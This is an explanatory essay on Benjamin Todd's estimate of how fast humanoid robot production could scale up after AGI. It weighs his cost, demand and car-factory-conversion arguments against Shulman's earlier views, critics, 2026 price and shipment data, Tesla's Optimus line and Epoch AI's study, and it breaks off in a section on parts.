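# Benjamin Todd's estimate of how fast robot production could scale up after AGI

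## What the essay asks, what it answers and where the idea came from

In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), Benjamin Todd estimated how fast production of humanoid robots could grow if they became good enough to do many of the physical jobs that people do now. Humanoid robots are general-purpose robots of roughly human shape and size that can use workplaces built for people. Todd estimated that production could reach about a billion robots a year within five years if car makers converted their plants to build them. Manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025, mostly for research and marketing, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI. Todd's estimate bears on how quickly the physical economy would change after AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work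 humans do at a competitive cost.

Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and ran it for ten years. He wrote the essay in a personal capacity and published it on his Substack newsletter on 12 January 2025 with the subtitle "Some notes on robot economics". He posted a link to it on the discussion forum LessWrong the same day, and 80,000 Hours later reposted the whole text.

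The wording has probably changed since then. In the comments under his LessWrong post, *Once robots can do physical jobs* (2025), Todd said he was reluctant to paste in full copies of his articles because he often updates them. One reader complained that he had left out the cost of servicing the robots, and Todd conceded that his hardware costs might be off by a factor of two. The current text includes a maintenance allowance that roughly doubles the hardware cost, so some of the early comments are about an earlier version.

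### The question and its conditions

Todd writes that robots today "barely have the dexterity of a toddler". He asks how soon they could be a major part of the workforce if their algorithms and hardware improved enough for them to do many physical human jobs.

Todd stresses that his estimate assumes robots that can "truly substitute for human jobs". He expects early robots to be clumsy, which would reduce demand, although a warehouse robot can be worth its cost without humanlike hands. In some settings regulators and customers may insist on better-than-human performance, as they do with self-driving cars, which could hold demand down for some years more. He also acknowledges that a public backlash could keep robots out of many uses altogether.

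Todd's main estimate, five years, concerns only how fast factories could scale up production once capable robots exist. Discussions of a robot boom often confuse this with when such robots will arrive and how much advanced AI would speed up their production. Todd gives no arrival date, though he remarks that progress in algorithms could bring capable robots sooner than most people expect. He also suggests that AI could make the build-out two to ten times faster than history would suggest, but he calls this a guess, and the five-year estimate doesn't depend on it. A reader could therefore accept that estimate while thinking useful humanoids are decades away, or expect them next year but think the factories would need twenty years.

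In practice, the arrival date and the pace of production are not fully independent. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025), Todd said that in his post he had imagined a sudden transition after which humanoid robots simply work, and that real progress would be more gradual, at least for a while. Robot makers would keep expanding in the meantime, so the scale-up would start from a higher level of production. In one scenario, Denain and Rivière put humanoid production at roughly 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, twenty times the 10,000 that Todd started from. But gradual progress also gives car companies less reason to drop their current work and retool all at once, and the five-year figure depends on their doing so.

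The link with AGI is software. Todd told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that, on his "super rough read", algorithms hold robots back more than hardware does, though he had heard others name the bottleneck as very precise motors and the sensors that let a hand hold an egg without crushing it. If he is right, capable robots could arrive abruptly, because developers can copy a better control program onto every suitable machine at once, although manufacturers would still have to build the machines.

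### The argument in brief

Todd argues that mass production would make humanoids cheap to build, perhaps a few thousand dollars each. At that price they would cost well under a dollar an hour to run, far less than a worker in a rich country, so employers would want on the order of a billion a year. Car factories already assemble enough machinery, by weight, to supply that many, and during the Second World War companies converted such factories to make tanks and aircraft within a few years. Advanced AI and the first robots could then speed up the construction of more factories. Todd concludes that production could reach a billion robots within five years, but adds that "it could also take much longer". Without the car factories, he thinks the growth would probably take decades, unless AI shortened it.

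### Some terms

An order-of-magnitude estimate is a rough calculation meant to be right to within a factor of about ten. A reader on LessWrong objected that not every car plant would convert to making robots, because people would still want cars. Todd replied that half the plants would still give half a billion robots a year, which left the basic picture unchanged. That is a fair reply for a number of robots, but such rough accuracy would not be enough for a number of years, since five years and fifty years differ by a factor of ten and describe very different futures.

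On a learning curve, unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time production doubles. Todd uses 20%, the figure for solar panels.

Annual production is the number of robots made in a year, and the stock is the number that exist at one time. Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. Annual production, the robot stock and the whole economy can each have a different doubling time, so the figure means little until one knows which quantity it describes.

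Suppose, for example, that manufacturers build 10,000 robots in the first year at $100,000 each, annual production doubles every year, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, and a robot wears out after three years.

| Year | Annual production | Cost per robot | Stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $100,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | $80,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 40,000 | $64,000 | 70,000 |
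| 4 | 80,000 | $51,200 | 140,000 |

By the fourth year, the cost has roughly halved and the first 10,000 machines have been scrapped. Going from 10,000 machines a year to a billion is a 100,000-fold increase, or nearly 17 doublings, and Todd points out that this would take 17 years at one doubling a year. To get there in five years, annual production would have to double about every three and a half months. Industry does not ordinarily grow that fast, so his argument depends heavily on factories that already exist.

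The billion in Todd's answer is annual production, although his summary ("a billion robots") could be read as the total in use. The difference matters to his opening question. If makers kept producing a billion a year and each robot lasted three years, the lifetime he assumes, the total would level off at about three billion. A robot running around the clock works about four times as many hours as a person on a forty-hour week, so three billion robots would supply the hours of roughly twelve billion full-time workers. On these numbers, robots would be more than "a major part of the workforce", and they would reach that point well before the total levelled off.

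### Carl Shulman's earlier version

Todd wrote on LessWrong that there was "nothing too new here if you've been following Carl Shulman for years", but that a reference article might still be useful. Shulman, an independent researcher, has published little on the subject under his own name but has set out his views in long interviews. Two of them contain most of what Todd later wrote down.

The earlier one is Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023). Before discussing robots, the two men suppose that AI has automated AI research and become far more capable than people. Patel doubts that existing robots are dexterous enough to make much use of that intelligence. Shulman grants that there are not many of them, and that hands are probably the scarcest part. He thinks hands are expensive partly because companies make them in tiny batches, and that they do so partly because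 nobody has the software to control them.

Shulman then compares the robot and car industries. Robot makers produce hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year and take in tens of billions of dollars. Car makers produce more than 60 million cars and take in over two trillion. He says that if car makers switched to robots and produced a similar mass of machines, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year. His precedent is also America's conversion of industry to war production in the Second World War, which took several years and had no superhuman intelligence to manage it. He concedes that a kilogram of high-end robot is worth more than a kilogram of car, but expects AI to remove most of the wage bill, since wages pay mostly for skill and judgement and only a little for lifting and moving things.

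That last point also suggests how production could start before the robots exist. Even in a factory, he argues, workers spend much of their time looking and deciding, and an AI could do that part through a phone and a headset while the person does the manual work. Billions of people, including office workers whose jobs AI had taken over, could build the first waves of robots this way. An industry ten times the size of today's car industry would produce 10 billion humanoids a year, and human physical labour would no longer matter much.

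Shulman then turns to doubling time, by which he means the time a whole system of robots, factories and supporting equipment needs to produce another system of equal size. A robot that costs $50,000 and does a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of factory work a year pays for itself within months, though he warns Patel that this is a financial return and that the physical return will diverge from it. Companies normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years or so, but an industry that wants to double within a year has to recover most of it in the first year, which raises capital costs about tenfold. He weighs this against savings of tenfold or more from scale, new technology and the end of human labour costs. He estimates that the robot population would double in less than a year, with the doubling time falling to months.

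The estimate depends less than one might fear on the two tenfold factors cancelling. If a robot's work is worth $300,000 a year, the payback time is two months. Rushing production raises that tenfold, to twenty months, and savings of only threefold would bring it back to just under seven. The $300,000 is the weaker point, because it is based on today's human wages, which would not last once there were a billion robots. The more important figure is how many hours of machine time it takes to make another machine, which Shulman did not work out for Patel.

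He got somewhat closer a year later, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, which Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris published on 27 June 2024. He repeats there that robots could pay for themselves in well under a year, and he adds a physical measure, the time a solar panel takes to generate the energy used to make it. The best panels in the sunniest places take about two-thirds of a year. The time is longer if the panel factories also have to multiply quickly, but Shulman expects another tenfold improvement of the kind the industry has already seen, and thinks a one-month doubling time for energy is achievable. He adds that some living things copy themselves much faster, such as duckweed, which takes a couple of days. This shows that physics permits rapid replication, but not that an industry of steel, motors and chips can come close to that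 speed.

Wiblin suggests to Shulman that an economy full of complicated goods might need years to double, because larger and more complicated organisms double more slowly in nature. Shulman accepts the trend but attributes much of it to scarce food and to the long education of each new human. He points out that farmers with unlimited feed can raise an enormous chicken in six weeks. He argues that neither limit would apply to machines that run on abundant power and copy their skills as software.

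Shulman also appeals to companies such as Tesla and Amazon, which have grown by 30% to 50% a year while building physical plant and training staff. Wiblin is not sure what this proves, since a growing company can draw people and equipment from the rest of the economy, while an entire economy cannot. Shulman answers that Tesla came to buy a significant share of the world's supply of the batteries it uses, so somebody must have built new capacity for it. He adds that chip makers and their suppliers hold back from expanding mainly because they fear demand will collapse after they invest. Both replies have some force, and the growth rates are good evidence that heavy industry can grow ten times faster than the economy around it. But they imply doubling roughly every two years, so Shulman has to rely on AI to argue for a doubling time of months.

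### What Todd added

Todd's essay is a few pages long, while the two interviews run to several hours and cover much besides robots. Shulman gave no weights for the car or the robot, no discount for the difficulty of conversion and no running cost per hour. Todd supplied all of these, so a reader who doubts one number can change it and see how the result changes. Forethought's *The industrial explosion*, a paper on automated physical growth, refers its readers to Todd for estimates.

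Todd also changed Shulman's claim. Shulman's figure of a billion robots a year is for a world in which superhuman AI designs the machines and directs the workers, and he predicts faster growth afterwards as robots build more robots. Todd leaves both effects out of his main estimate and includes them only in the rough multiplier at the end. This makes his five-year estimate easier to check, because readers can compare it with what car companies have done before. It also makes the claim bolder in one respect, because human managers and workers have to carry out the conversion without AI's help.

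## What a robot would cost to make and run, and how many would be wanted

Employers would want a billion robots a year only if robots were very cheap, so Todd begins with the price.

### The cost of building one

Todd starts from humanoids that cost about $100,000 each, with manufacturers making perhaps 10,000 a year. He then assumes that the cost falls 20% each time cumulative production doubles, as it has for solar panels. A thousandfold increase, to 10 million a year, is about ten doublings, which would cut the cost by almost 90%, to about $10,000. That is roughly what it costs to make a car. A humanoid needs only about a tenth as much material as a car, so Todd thinks the cost could eventually fall another tenfold, to $1,000. He doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine motor control stay hard to make.

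The result depends heavily on the 20% figure. Todd says estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%, and he considers 20% a reasonable middle. The results across that range are as follows, each starting from a cost of $100,000 per robot and production of 10,000 robots a year.

| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost at 10 million a year | Cost at 1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $60,000 | $43,000 |
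| 20% | $10,700 | $2,500 |
| 40% | $600 | $20 |

The 40% row ends at an absurd $20 per robot, which would not buy 80 kilograms of steel. The 5% row is quite possible, and in that case mass production never makes the robot cheap. At 20%, the learning curve alone brings the cost down to $2,500 at a billion robots a year, which is mildly reassuring because it is close to Todd's $2,000. But using less material is one of the ways an industry moves down its learning curve, so applying both the full curve and the materials discount would count some savings twice.

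Engineers usually fit learning curves to cumulative output (all the units ever made), whereas Todd uses annual production. The choice hardly matters while production grows at a steady exponential rate, because the two rise together. But when production levels off, cumulative output keeps rising, so a curve fitted to it predicts further cost reductions. On Todd's five-year path, another five years at a billion robots a year would double cumulative output about two and a half times and cut the cost by about another 40%.

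The materials step is shakier. Todd's weights, 80 kilograms for a robot and 1,500 for a car, would justify an even bigger discount, but weight is a poor guide to the cost of a machine made largely of joints. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts actuators, the motorised units that move the joints, at 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. At that share, a $2,000 robot could contain only $800 to $1,200 of actuators. Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force, in a typical humanoid. At one reducer per joint, that leaves $20 to $60 for each joint, including the motor. Tesla's current Optimus robot also has roughly 50 actuators in each hand.

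Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, is less optimistic about cost. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he expects a humanoid to cost tens of thousands of dollars at the volumes car makers reach. He bases this on the similarity of the parts to a car's and on a few current prices, without a detailed calculation. His figure is at least double what Todd's curve gives for similar volumes, and about ten or more times Todd's final figure of $2,000.

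### Prices in 2026

Todd's starting price of $100,000 looked high even when he wrote. At a trade show in January 2025, the Chinese company Unitree presented its G1 humanoid at $16,000 and its rival EngineAI presented one at $13,700, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Humanoid Robot Price Break*. But $100,000 was reasonable for a more sophisticated machine. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2024 that humanoids cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to manufacture, according to *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* (Gonzales, 2026).

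Prices have dropped since. In August 2026 Gonzales found Unitree's smallest walking humanoid, the R1, listed from $4,900, the G1 at $13,500 and the larger H2 at $29,900, though the H2 Plus still cost $100,000. In June, Unitree cut the R1's starting price in China by a quarter, from 39,900 yuan to 29,900, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). In TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026), EngineAI's chief executive says a humanoid that can do practical work now costs under 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), down from more than a million yuan three years earlier.

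Unitree's figures don't fit the learning curve well. Li (2026), in *Humanoid robots enter mass market*, takes them from the company's prospectus and filings. The average selling price fell by 72% between 2023 and the first three quarters of 2025, from 593,000 yuan to 167,000. The average production cost fell by only 15%, from 73,200 yuan to 62,200, so nearly all of the price cut came out of Unitree's margin. By Denain and Rivière's count, worldwide humanoid production was doubling about every six months in this period. If Unitree's output grew only that fast, its production cost fell by about 4% per doubling, just below the bottom of Todd's range. This is a crude test, because the mix of models may have changed over those years, but it is a reason to be wary of the 20% figure.

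Unitree already builds humanoids for 62,200 yuan (about $9,000) each, less than Todd expected them to cost once production reached 10 million a year, but these robots can't do the jobs he has in mind. More capable robots cost far more. In August 2026, the trade publication The Robot Report cited a leading developer who put the cost at several hundred thousand dollars each. Nobody yet makes a humanoid that can replace a worker across many jobs, so the true starting point of the cost curve is unknown.

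### The cost of an hour's work

Todd assumes that a robot works around the clock for three years, or 26,280 hours. He allows 33% of the purchase price a year for maintenance and 0.3 kilowatts of electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. The AI costs $10 an hour at first, and that cost falls by two-thirds every year for six years.

| Cost per hour | $10,000 robot | $2,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $0.38 | $0.08 |
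| Maintenance | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| AI, after six years | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Total | $0.80 | $0.20 |

At first, AI would cost $10 an hour, so both robots would cost between $10 and $11 an hour and the price of the body would barely matter. Todd based the $10 on how fast a person reads and writes, about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute. He multiplied that by ten to cover video and checking, then priced the resulting 180,000 tokens an hour at the rates for o1, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time.

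That cost has fallen roughly as he expected. Since 1 December 2026 Google Cloud has charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for its Gemini 4 Argon model. At those rates 180,000 tokens cost between $0.72 and $3.60, and a robot presumably uses more input than output tokens, which would put its cost in the lower half of that range. A threefold yearly fall from $10 would have reached about $1.20 by now. Google's robot-reasoning model costs half as much as Argon, according to Maxim AI's *gemini-robotics-er-2-preview Cost Calculator*. The number of tokens is less certain than the price, since a robot reacting to camera images many times a second might need far more than 180,000 an hour. Binder makes the more basic point that AI labour is hard to price before it exists.

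Round-the-clock work is a stronger assumption. Gonzales reports a claim by the robot maker Figure that its Figure 02 model ran for more than 1,250 hours during 11 months at a BMW plant. That is about 16% of the hours in the period if one robot did all the work, and less per robot if several shared it. At 16%, hardware and maintenance for a $10,000 robot with a three-year life would cost nearly $5 an hour instead of $0.76. This is still a small fraction of a rich-country wage, so robots could cost less than human workers even if some of the estimates are far off. Another company, 1X, rents out a home humanoid for $499 a month, or $0.68 for every hour in the month. That price is already within Todd's range, but the robot arrives with only basic autonomy, and a 1X employee can supervise it remotely during tasks it hasn't learned.

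### Wear and repair

The sharpest criticism on LessWrong was about maintenance. One commenter described flights to the manufacturing city of Monterrey, Mexico, full of technicians going to service factory equipment, and said someone has to pay for their travel and hotels as well as their time. Todd replied that a robot with a three-year life shouldn't need a huge amount of upkeep, and that after a big scale-up, robot repair shops would be as common as garages. He guessed that maintaining a car costs less than 10% of its price per year.

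A further comment quantified the objection using cars. The average American drives 45,000 miles in three years. A car that ran 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in that time, and would probably need two new engines and three transmissions if it lasted at all. With 22 times the use, maintenance might cost 220% of the purchase price instead of 10%.

Even if owners paid that 220% every year, a $10,000 robot would cost just under $3 an hour and a $2,000 robot about $0.60. They would not pay that much, because the same money would buy a new robot every five and a half months. The price of a replacement limits the repair bill, so repair matters less as robots get cheaper. The need for technicians is harder to avoid. Todd's allowance for a $2,000 robot is $660 a year, which wouldn't pay for many visits by a specialist, so repairs would have to be quick and local, or robots would have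 to do them.

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks the need for repairs is one of the main reasons humanoids will spread slowly. He debated Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is about when machines could sustain themselves without human labour, a harder goal than Todd's. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. He adds that a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would not be worth having. By Todd's method, a $10,000 robot scrapped after a week of continuous work would cost about $60 an hour. It would need to last two weeks to match a wage of $30 an hour.

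Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are cost-effective and easy to repair. He and Todd disagree partly because Todd starts counting from robots that can already replace people, while Lee includes the years of engineering that make a prototype durable. Lee's main precedent is Starship, whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere six years earlier but didn't. However, he thinks thin margins were partly to blame, and Todd, in his LessWrong comments, imagined early profit margins of 90% or more. The driverless taxi company Waymo supports Lee's case better, because it has a valuable product that works and still needs years to expand.

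### Bodies or brains

Cotra leans towards the view that humanoids are of so little use today because of bad software, not bad hardware. If she is right, better software could make existing designs useful, and their production trend would be a fair starting point for a forecast. Lee thinks current robot hands are nowhere near good enough, because handling an object without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Cotra would like to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the problem is cost, which might fall far enough as more hands are made.

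Binder agrees with her. He points out that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Karol Hausman of the robotics company Physical Intelligence takes a similar view in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. He says that hands have improved a lot, but that robots could have been cooking with simple grippers before now if their software had been good enough. His company makes such software, so he has an interest in that view.

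The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, disagrees. He has an interest too, since his current company sells wheeled robots for warehouses. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that before machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, engineers already had a good way to record each signal and prepare it for the learning system, and that nobody has one for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and in one laboratory video a woman with numbed fingertips takes four times as long as usual to pick up and light a match. Yet Tesla and Figure planned to train their humanoids on video of people at work. Brooks calls this "probably dumb" and expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

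Evidence against his view came within months. His essay, published in September 2025, cites fifteen household tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson had proposed as a "robot Olympics", such as using a key and cleaning peanut butter off a hand. By December, Physical Intelligence had robots doing most of them. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that it took a model with broad training in robot control and trained it further on each task, usually with under nine hours of new data. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average, while a comparison model without the broad robot training never succeeded.

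Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the company's robots completed 11 of the 15 tasks within months, and Holson said they had no force sensing. Cameras on their wrists recorded how the rubber fingers and the objects bent, and the model inferred the forces from that. He now expects home robots to take at least six years, down from at least 15.

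This is strong evidence against the claim that robots need touch for such work, though they may still need it for other tasks. Brooks gives the example of finding the right object in a bag by feel, where a camera sees little. Hardware was also a minor limit, because the company's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool. And a robot that fails half the time can't replace a worker. Holson says that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make it fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take ten times as much data. On balance, the evidence supports Cotra's view of what limits robots now. Lee's worry about durability remains, since none of these demonstrations lasted for months of continuous work.

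### How many employers would want

Todd thinks demand could quickly reach about a billion robots a year, because billions of people do physical jobs and robots could also do work too boring or dangerous for humans. If each robot lasts three years, that rate would support a stock of three billion. He suggests there might eventually be several robots per person, mostly in mining, construction and factories, and that maintaining that many might take 10 billion a year. This would support a stock of 30 billion, or three to four per person alive today.

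Todd's figure of a billion robots a year is sensitive to robot prices and wages, though he doesn't derive it from them. At $2,000 each, a billion robots a year would cost $2 trillion, about the car industry's annual revenue. At $30,000, a figure Binder uses, they would cost $30 trillion, around a quarter of world output. Todd's method puts the running cost of a $30,000 robot at about $2.30 an hour. That is far below American wages, but a great many people who do physical work earn less. At Binder's price, robots would replace labour in rich countries first, and a billion a year looks a long way off unless they also do plenty of work that nobody does today.

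Humanoids' clumsiness, the first limit Todd names, would also push buyers towards other machines. Lee expects firms to keep using specialised robots for 95 to 99% of a job and to hire a person for the rest. The Robot Report likewise argues that a firm able to keep an expensive humanoid busy on several shifts could get more done by spending the same money on specialised equipment. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned equipment to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs. He says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong.

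Todd also expects some institutions to demand that robots be safer than humans, and Brooks gives a physical reason why this may be hard for walking robots. A humanoid stays upright by driving its legs hard whenever it stumbles. A robot twice the height with the same proportions has eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy to recover. If it falls anyway, its legs can badly injure a bystander. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, and doubts that regulators will certify one to work among people until somebody finds a safer design. Robots could work without that certification in mines and fenced-off parts of factories, but not in homes or hospitals.

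The last of Todd's limits is a public backlash that bars robots from many uses. Binder doubts that bans would hold, because the profits would be enormous and production would move to whichever state or country allowed it. This is a good argument about where the factories would go but a weaker one about demand, since a country that banned robots from its care homes would not buy any for that use, however many its neighbours built.

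## Whether car factories could make a billion robots a year

Todd thinks the car industry could make a billion robots a year if employers wanted that many. Car makers produce about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each weigh 135 billion kilograms in total. That is the weight of about 1.7 billion robots at 80 kilograms each. Todd halves this to 0.84 billion because he expects converted car factories to be less efficient, then rounds up to a billion.

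The calculation assumes that a car plant could produce the same weight of robots as it does of cars, or about nine robots in place of each car. That is doubtful because much of a car's weight is in large pieces such as body panels, seats and glass, while a humanoid consists mostly of joints. One reader on LessWrong wanted a large adjustment because a robot has more motors and joints than a whole car, and another expected the densely packed parts to take more machine time. Todd replied that lighter parts are apparently easier to work with, but agreed that he should have allowed a factor of two for the harder processing. The current text includes that factor, but he cites no manufacturing data for it and asks readers who know the industry how feasible conversion would be.

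A commenter on Todd's Substack was pessimistic, arguing that factories are rarely the bottleneck because a big car plant depends on a whole region of suppliers, and a shortage of one part can stop the line. The commenter added that robots need finer assembly than cars, which tolerate small errors, and that someone has to test and calibrate each robot's whole body. The commenter compared humanoids to surgical robots and to the chambers of chip-making machines, which cost about $3 million each, and thought that getting from "lab to fab" would take 20 years.

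The claim that such machines are still made by hand in laboratories is out of date, though the worry about suppliers is less so. Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Its rival AgiBot had reached 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

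Todd can accommodate some of these objections, as he did the one about converting only half the plants, because his estimate is so rough. He has since widened it to a range, with his original figure at the top. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, which 80,000 Hours first published on 4 February 2026, he wrote that converted car factories could possibly produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. He doesn't explain the lower figure there or say how long the conversion would take.

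### How many robots fit in a car plant

Another way to estimate capacity is by floor area, though neither Todd nor Epoch AI does this calculation. Denain and Rivière estimate that a car plant makes about 0.1 cars per square foot a year and that a humanoid plant could make about 0.09 robots. Those figures imply that the world's car plants cover some 900 million square feet and that the same space would produce about 80 million robots a year. That is a tenth of Todd's original figure and close to the bottom of his new range.

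The figure of 0.09 robots per square foot a year is shaky, however, because it comes from one small factory. The American company Agility makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year there, in 70,000 square feet, and is aiming for 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume that the factory's true capacity is 60% of that target. Its actual output per square foot is at most a tenth of what they assume, but a plant built for millions of robots might use its space much better than one built for thousands.

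Tesla has replaced the Model S and Model X lines at its plant in Fremont, California, with one for its Optimus humanoid robot. The old lines could make about 100,000 cars a year, and Tesla designed the new one to make a million robots a year. If it reaches that rate, it will make ten robots for every car the old lines could make, almost exactly the ratio Todd's calculation by weight implies.

The last cars came off the old lines in May 2026, and crews cleared those lines in 46 days, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *特斯拉46天火速拆除Model S/X產線 弗里蒙特工廠全面轉型迎接Optimus機器人生產* (2026). On 21 October Tesla announced that its first robots of mass-production quality had come off the new line. The refit took less than six months, slightly faster than the 6 to 10 months Denain and Rivière give for refitting an American car plant.

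Raising output is taking longer. Elon Musk told investors in October that the line would need at least another year to reach its full rate of about 20,000 robots a week (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Parts of the design are still changing, and the hands and custom gears are among the hardest components. A month earlier, Tesla was building several hundred robots a week, with hands that broke and suppliers that couldn't keep up, according to a report covered in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Optimus has about 10,000 parts, so the slowest supplier limits output (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Tesla is also preparing a line in Texas with a long-term target of 10 million robots a year, and making a billion a year would take a hundred lines of that size.

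Tesla seems to have reused very little of the car plant's machinery. Crews removed the conveyors and robot arms and dug out the concrete pits. Tesla then installed new equipment, including lines from Germany and dozens of smaller lines for actuators, batteries and other parts, according to 财联社's *马斯克发布大合照* (2026). Reusing the plant mainly saved the time needed to put up a building. If other car makers had to do the same, converting the world's car plants would mean replacing most of their machinery at once, and the companies that make it would have to expand first.

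### Whether five years is enough

Todd's five-year timeline also requires extraordinarily fast growth. The table shows how long annual production would take to reach a billion robots at several growth rates, starting from either Todd's figure of 10,000 a year or 100,000, which is closer to current output.

| Growth in annual production | From 10,000 a year | From 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year, as many large companies have managed | 44 years | 35 years |
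| Doubling every year, as Tesla's car output did in many years | 17 years | 13 years |
| 2.8-fold a year, US fighter planes in the Second World War | 11 years | 9 years |
| 4.65-fold a year, US synthetic rubber in the same war | 7.5 years | 6 years |
| Tenfold a year | 5 years | 4 years |

Estimates of current output vary. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide and Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance put China's shipments alone at over 30,000. The head of another Chinese industry group said more than 40,000, but 廖 (2026) cautions in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that the group did not disclose in its report how it counted them. Morgan Stanley has raised its full-year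 forecast of Chinese shipments from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao (2026) in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*. Output in 2026 will probably be three to six times the 2025 figure of 16,000, so 100,000 a year is a slightly generous starting point.

The wartime rates come from Denain and Rivière. American tank production grew 4.47-fold a year, almost as fast as synthetic rubber, but nothing on their list grew tenfold a year. Even with huge government funding, the rubber industry took four years to build up from almost nothing.

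Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, nevertheless guessed in a comment on Todd's LessWrong post that robot production might grow about tenfold a year and reach a billion a year in five years. He imagined a world without AI managers in which everybody treated humanoid robots as the key to winning a war. He based his guess on a quick look at the data for combat aircraft, whose production he thought had grown tenfold in the first year or two of mobilisation and then roughly doubled each year. But at that pace, robot production would take about 15 years to grow from 10,000 to a billion a year.

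Todd roughly agreed with Kokotajlo's guess, but said that tenfold growth for five years "sounds like a lot" and that wartime producers hadn't quite managed it. He expected enormous profits to drive the expansion, but said incentives and coordination had probably been stronger in the war. In another comment, he estimated that a more ordinary path would take 20 to 30 years at the long end.

The best-known wartime case is Willow Run, the bomber factory that the US government asked Ford to build. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber an hour, according to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay by one of the scenario's contributors. The essay attributes this to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. Willow Run shows that a car company can quickly learn to make something much more complicated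 than a car, but it was a new plant, so it is weaker evidence of how useful an old car plant would be. Three years is also a large part of Todd's five, and an aircraft company had already designed the bomber.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Denain and Rivière published the most detailed study of the question in April 2026. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building robots. Todd's main estimate makes the same assumptions, so the two are comparable. Denain and Rivière look first at how other industries grew after a sudden rise in demand, and then at the factories and parts that robot makers would need.

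In the cases they consider most comparable, a demand shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter production, for example, had been growing 1.25-fold a year and sped up to 2.8-fold. They then suppose that a breakthrough in robot capabilities causes such a shock at the end of 2027, when they assume humanoid production has reached about 200,000 a year and its doubling time has lengthened from six months to nine. They don't trust the six-month trend because it started from tiny numbers and because today's research and marketing purchases are a poor guide to later demand. Three years of wartime-style acceleration would bring production to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

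They look three years ahead, while Todd looks five. If the same growth continued for another two years, production would reach about 100 million to a billion robots a year. This happens to match Todd's revised range, with his original estimate again at the top, but it depends on their much higher starting point.

Their second approach gives lower numbers, partly because new plants take time to build. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money isn't a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, so refitting old ones is more useful there. Building capacity would therefore take most of 2028, leaving about two years of full-speed production before the end of 2030.

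Making 10 million robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space and 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, which looks manageable. At the same ratios, a billion robots a year would take 11 billion square feet, about twelve times the area of all the world's car plants, and 4 to 12 million workers. Better use of floor space could greatly reduce the area needed, as Tesla hopes to show.

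### Parts

Many robot parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year and tens of billions of bearings, far more than millions of robots would use. The parts in short supply are the precision ones that move the joints and measure their position and force. Denain and Rivière calculate how many humanoids the current world output of each part could supply if robot makers bought all of it. The last column divides a billion by that number.

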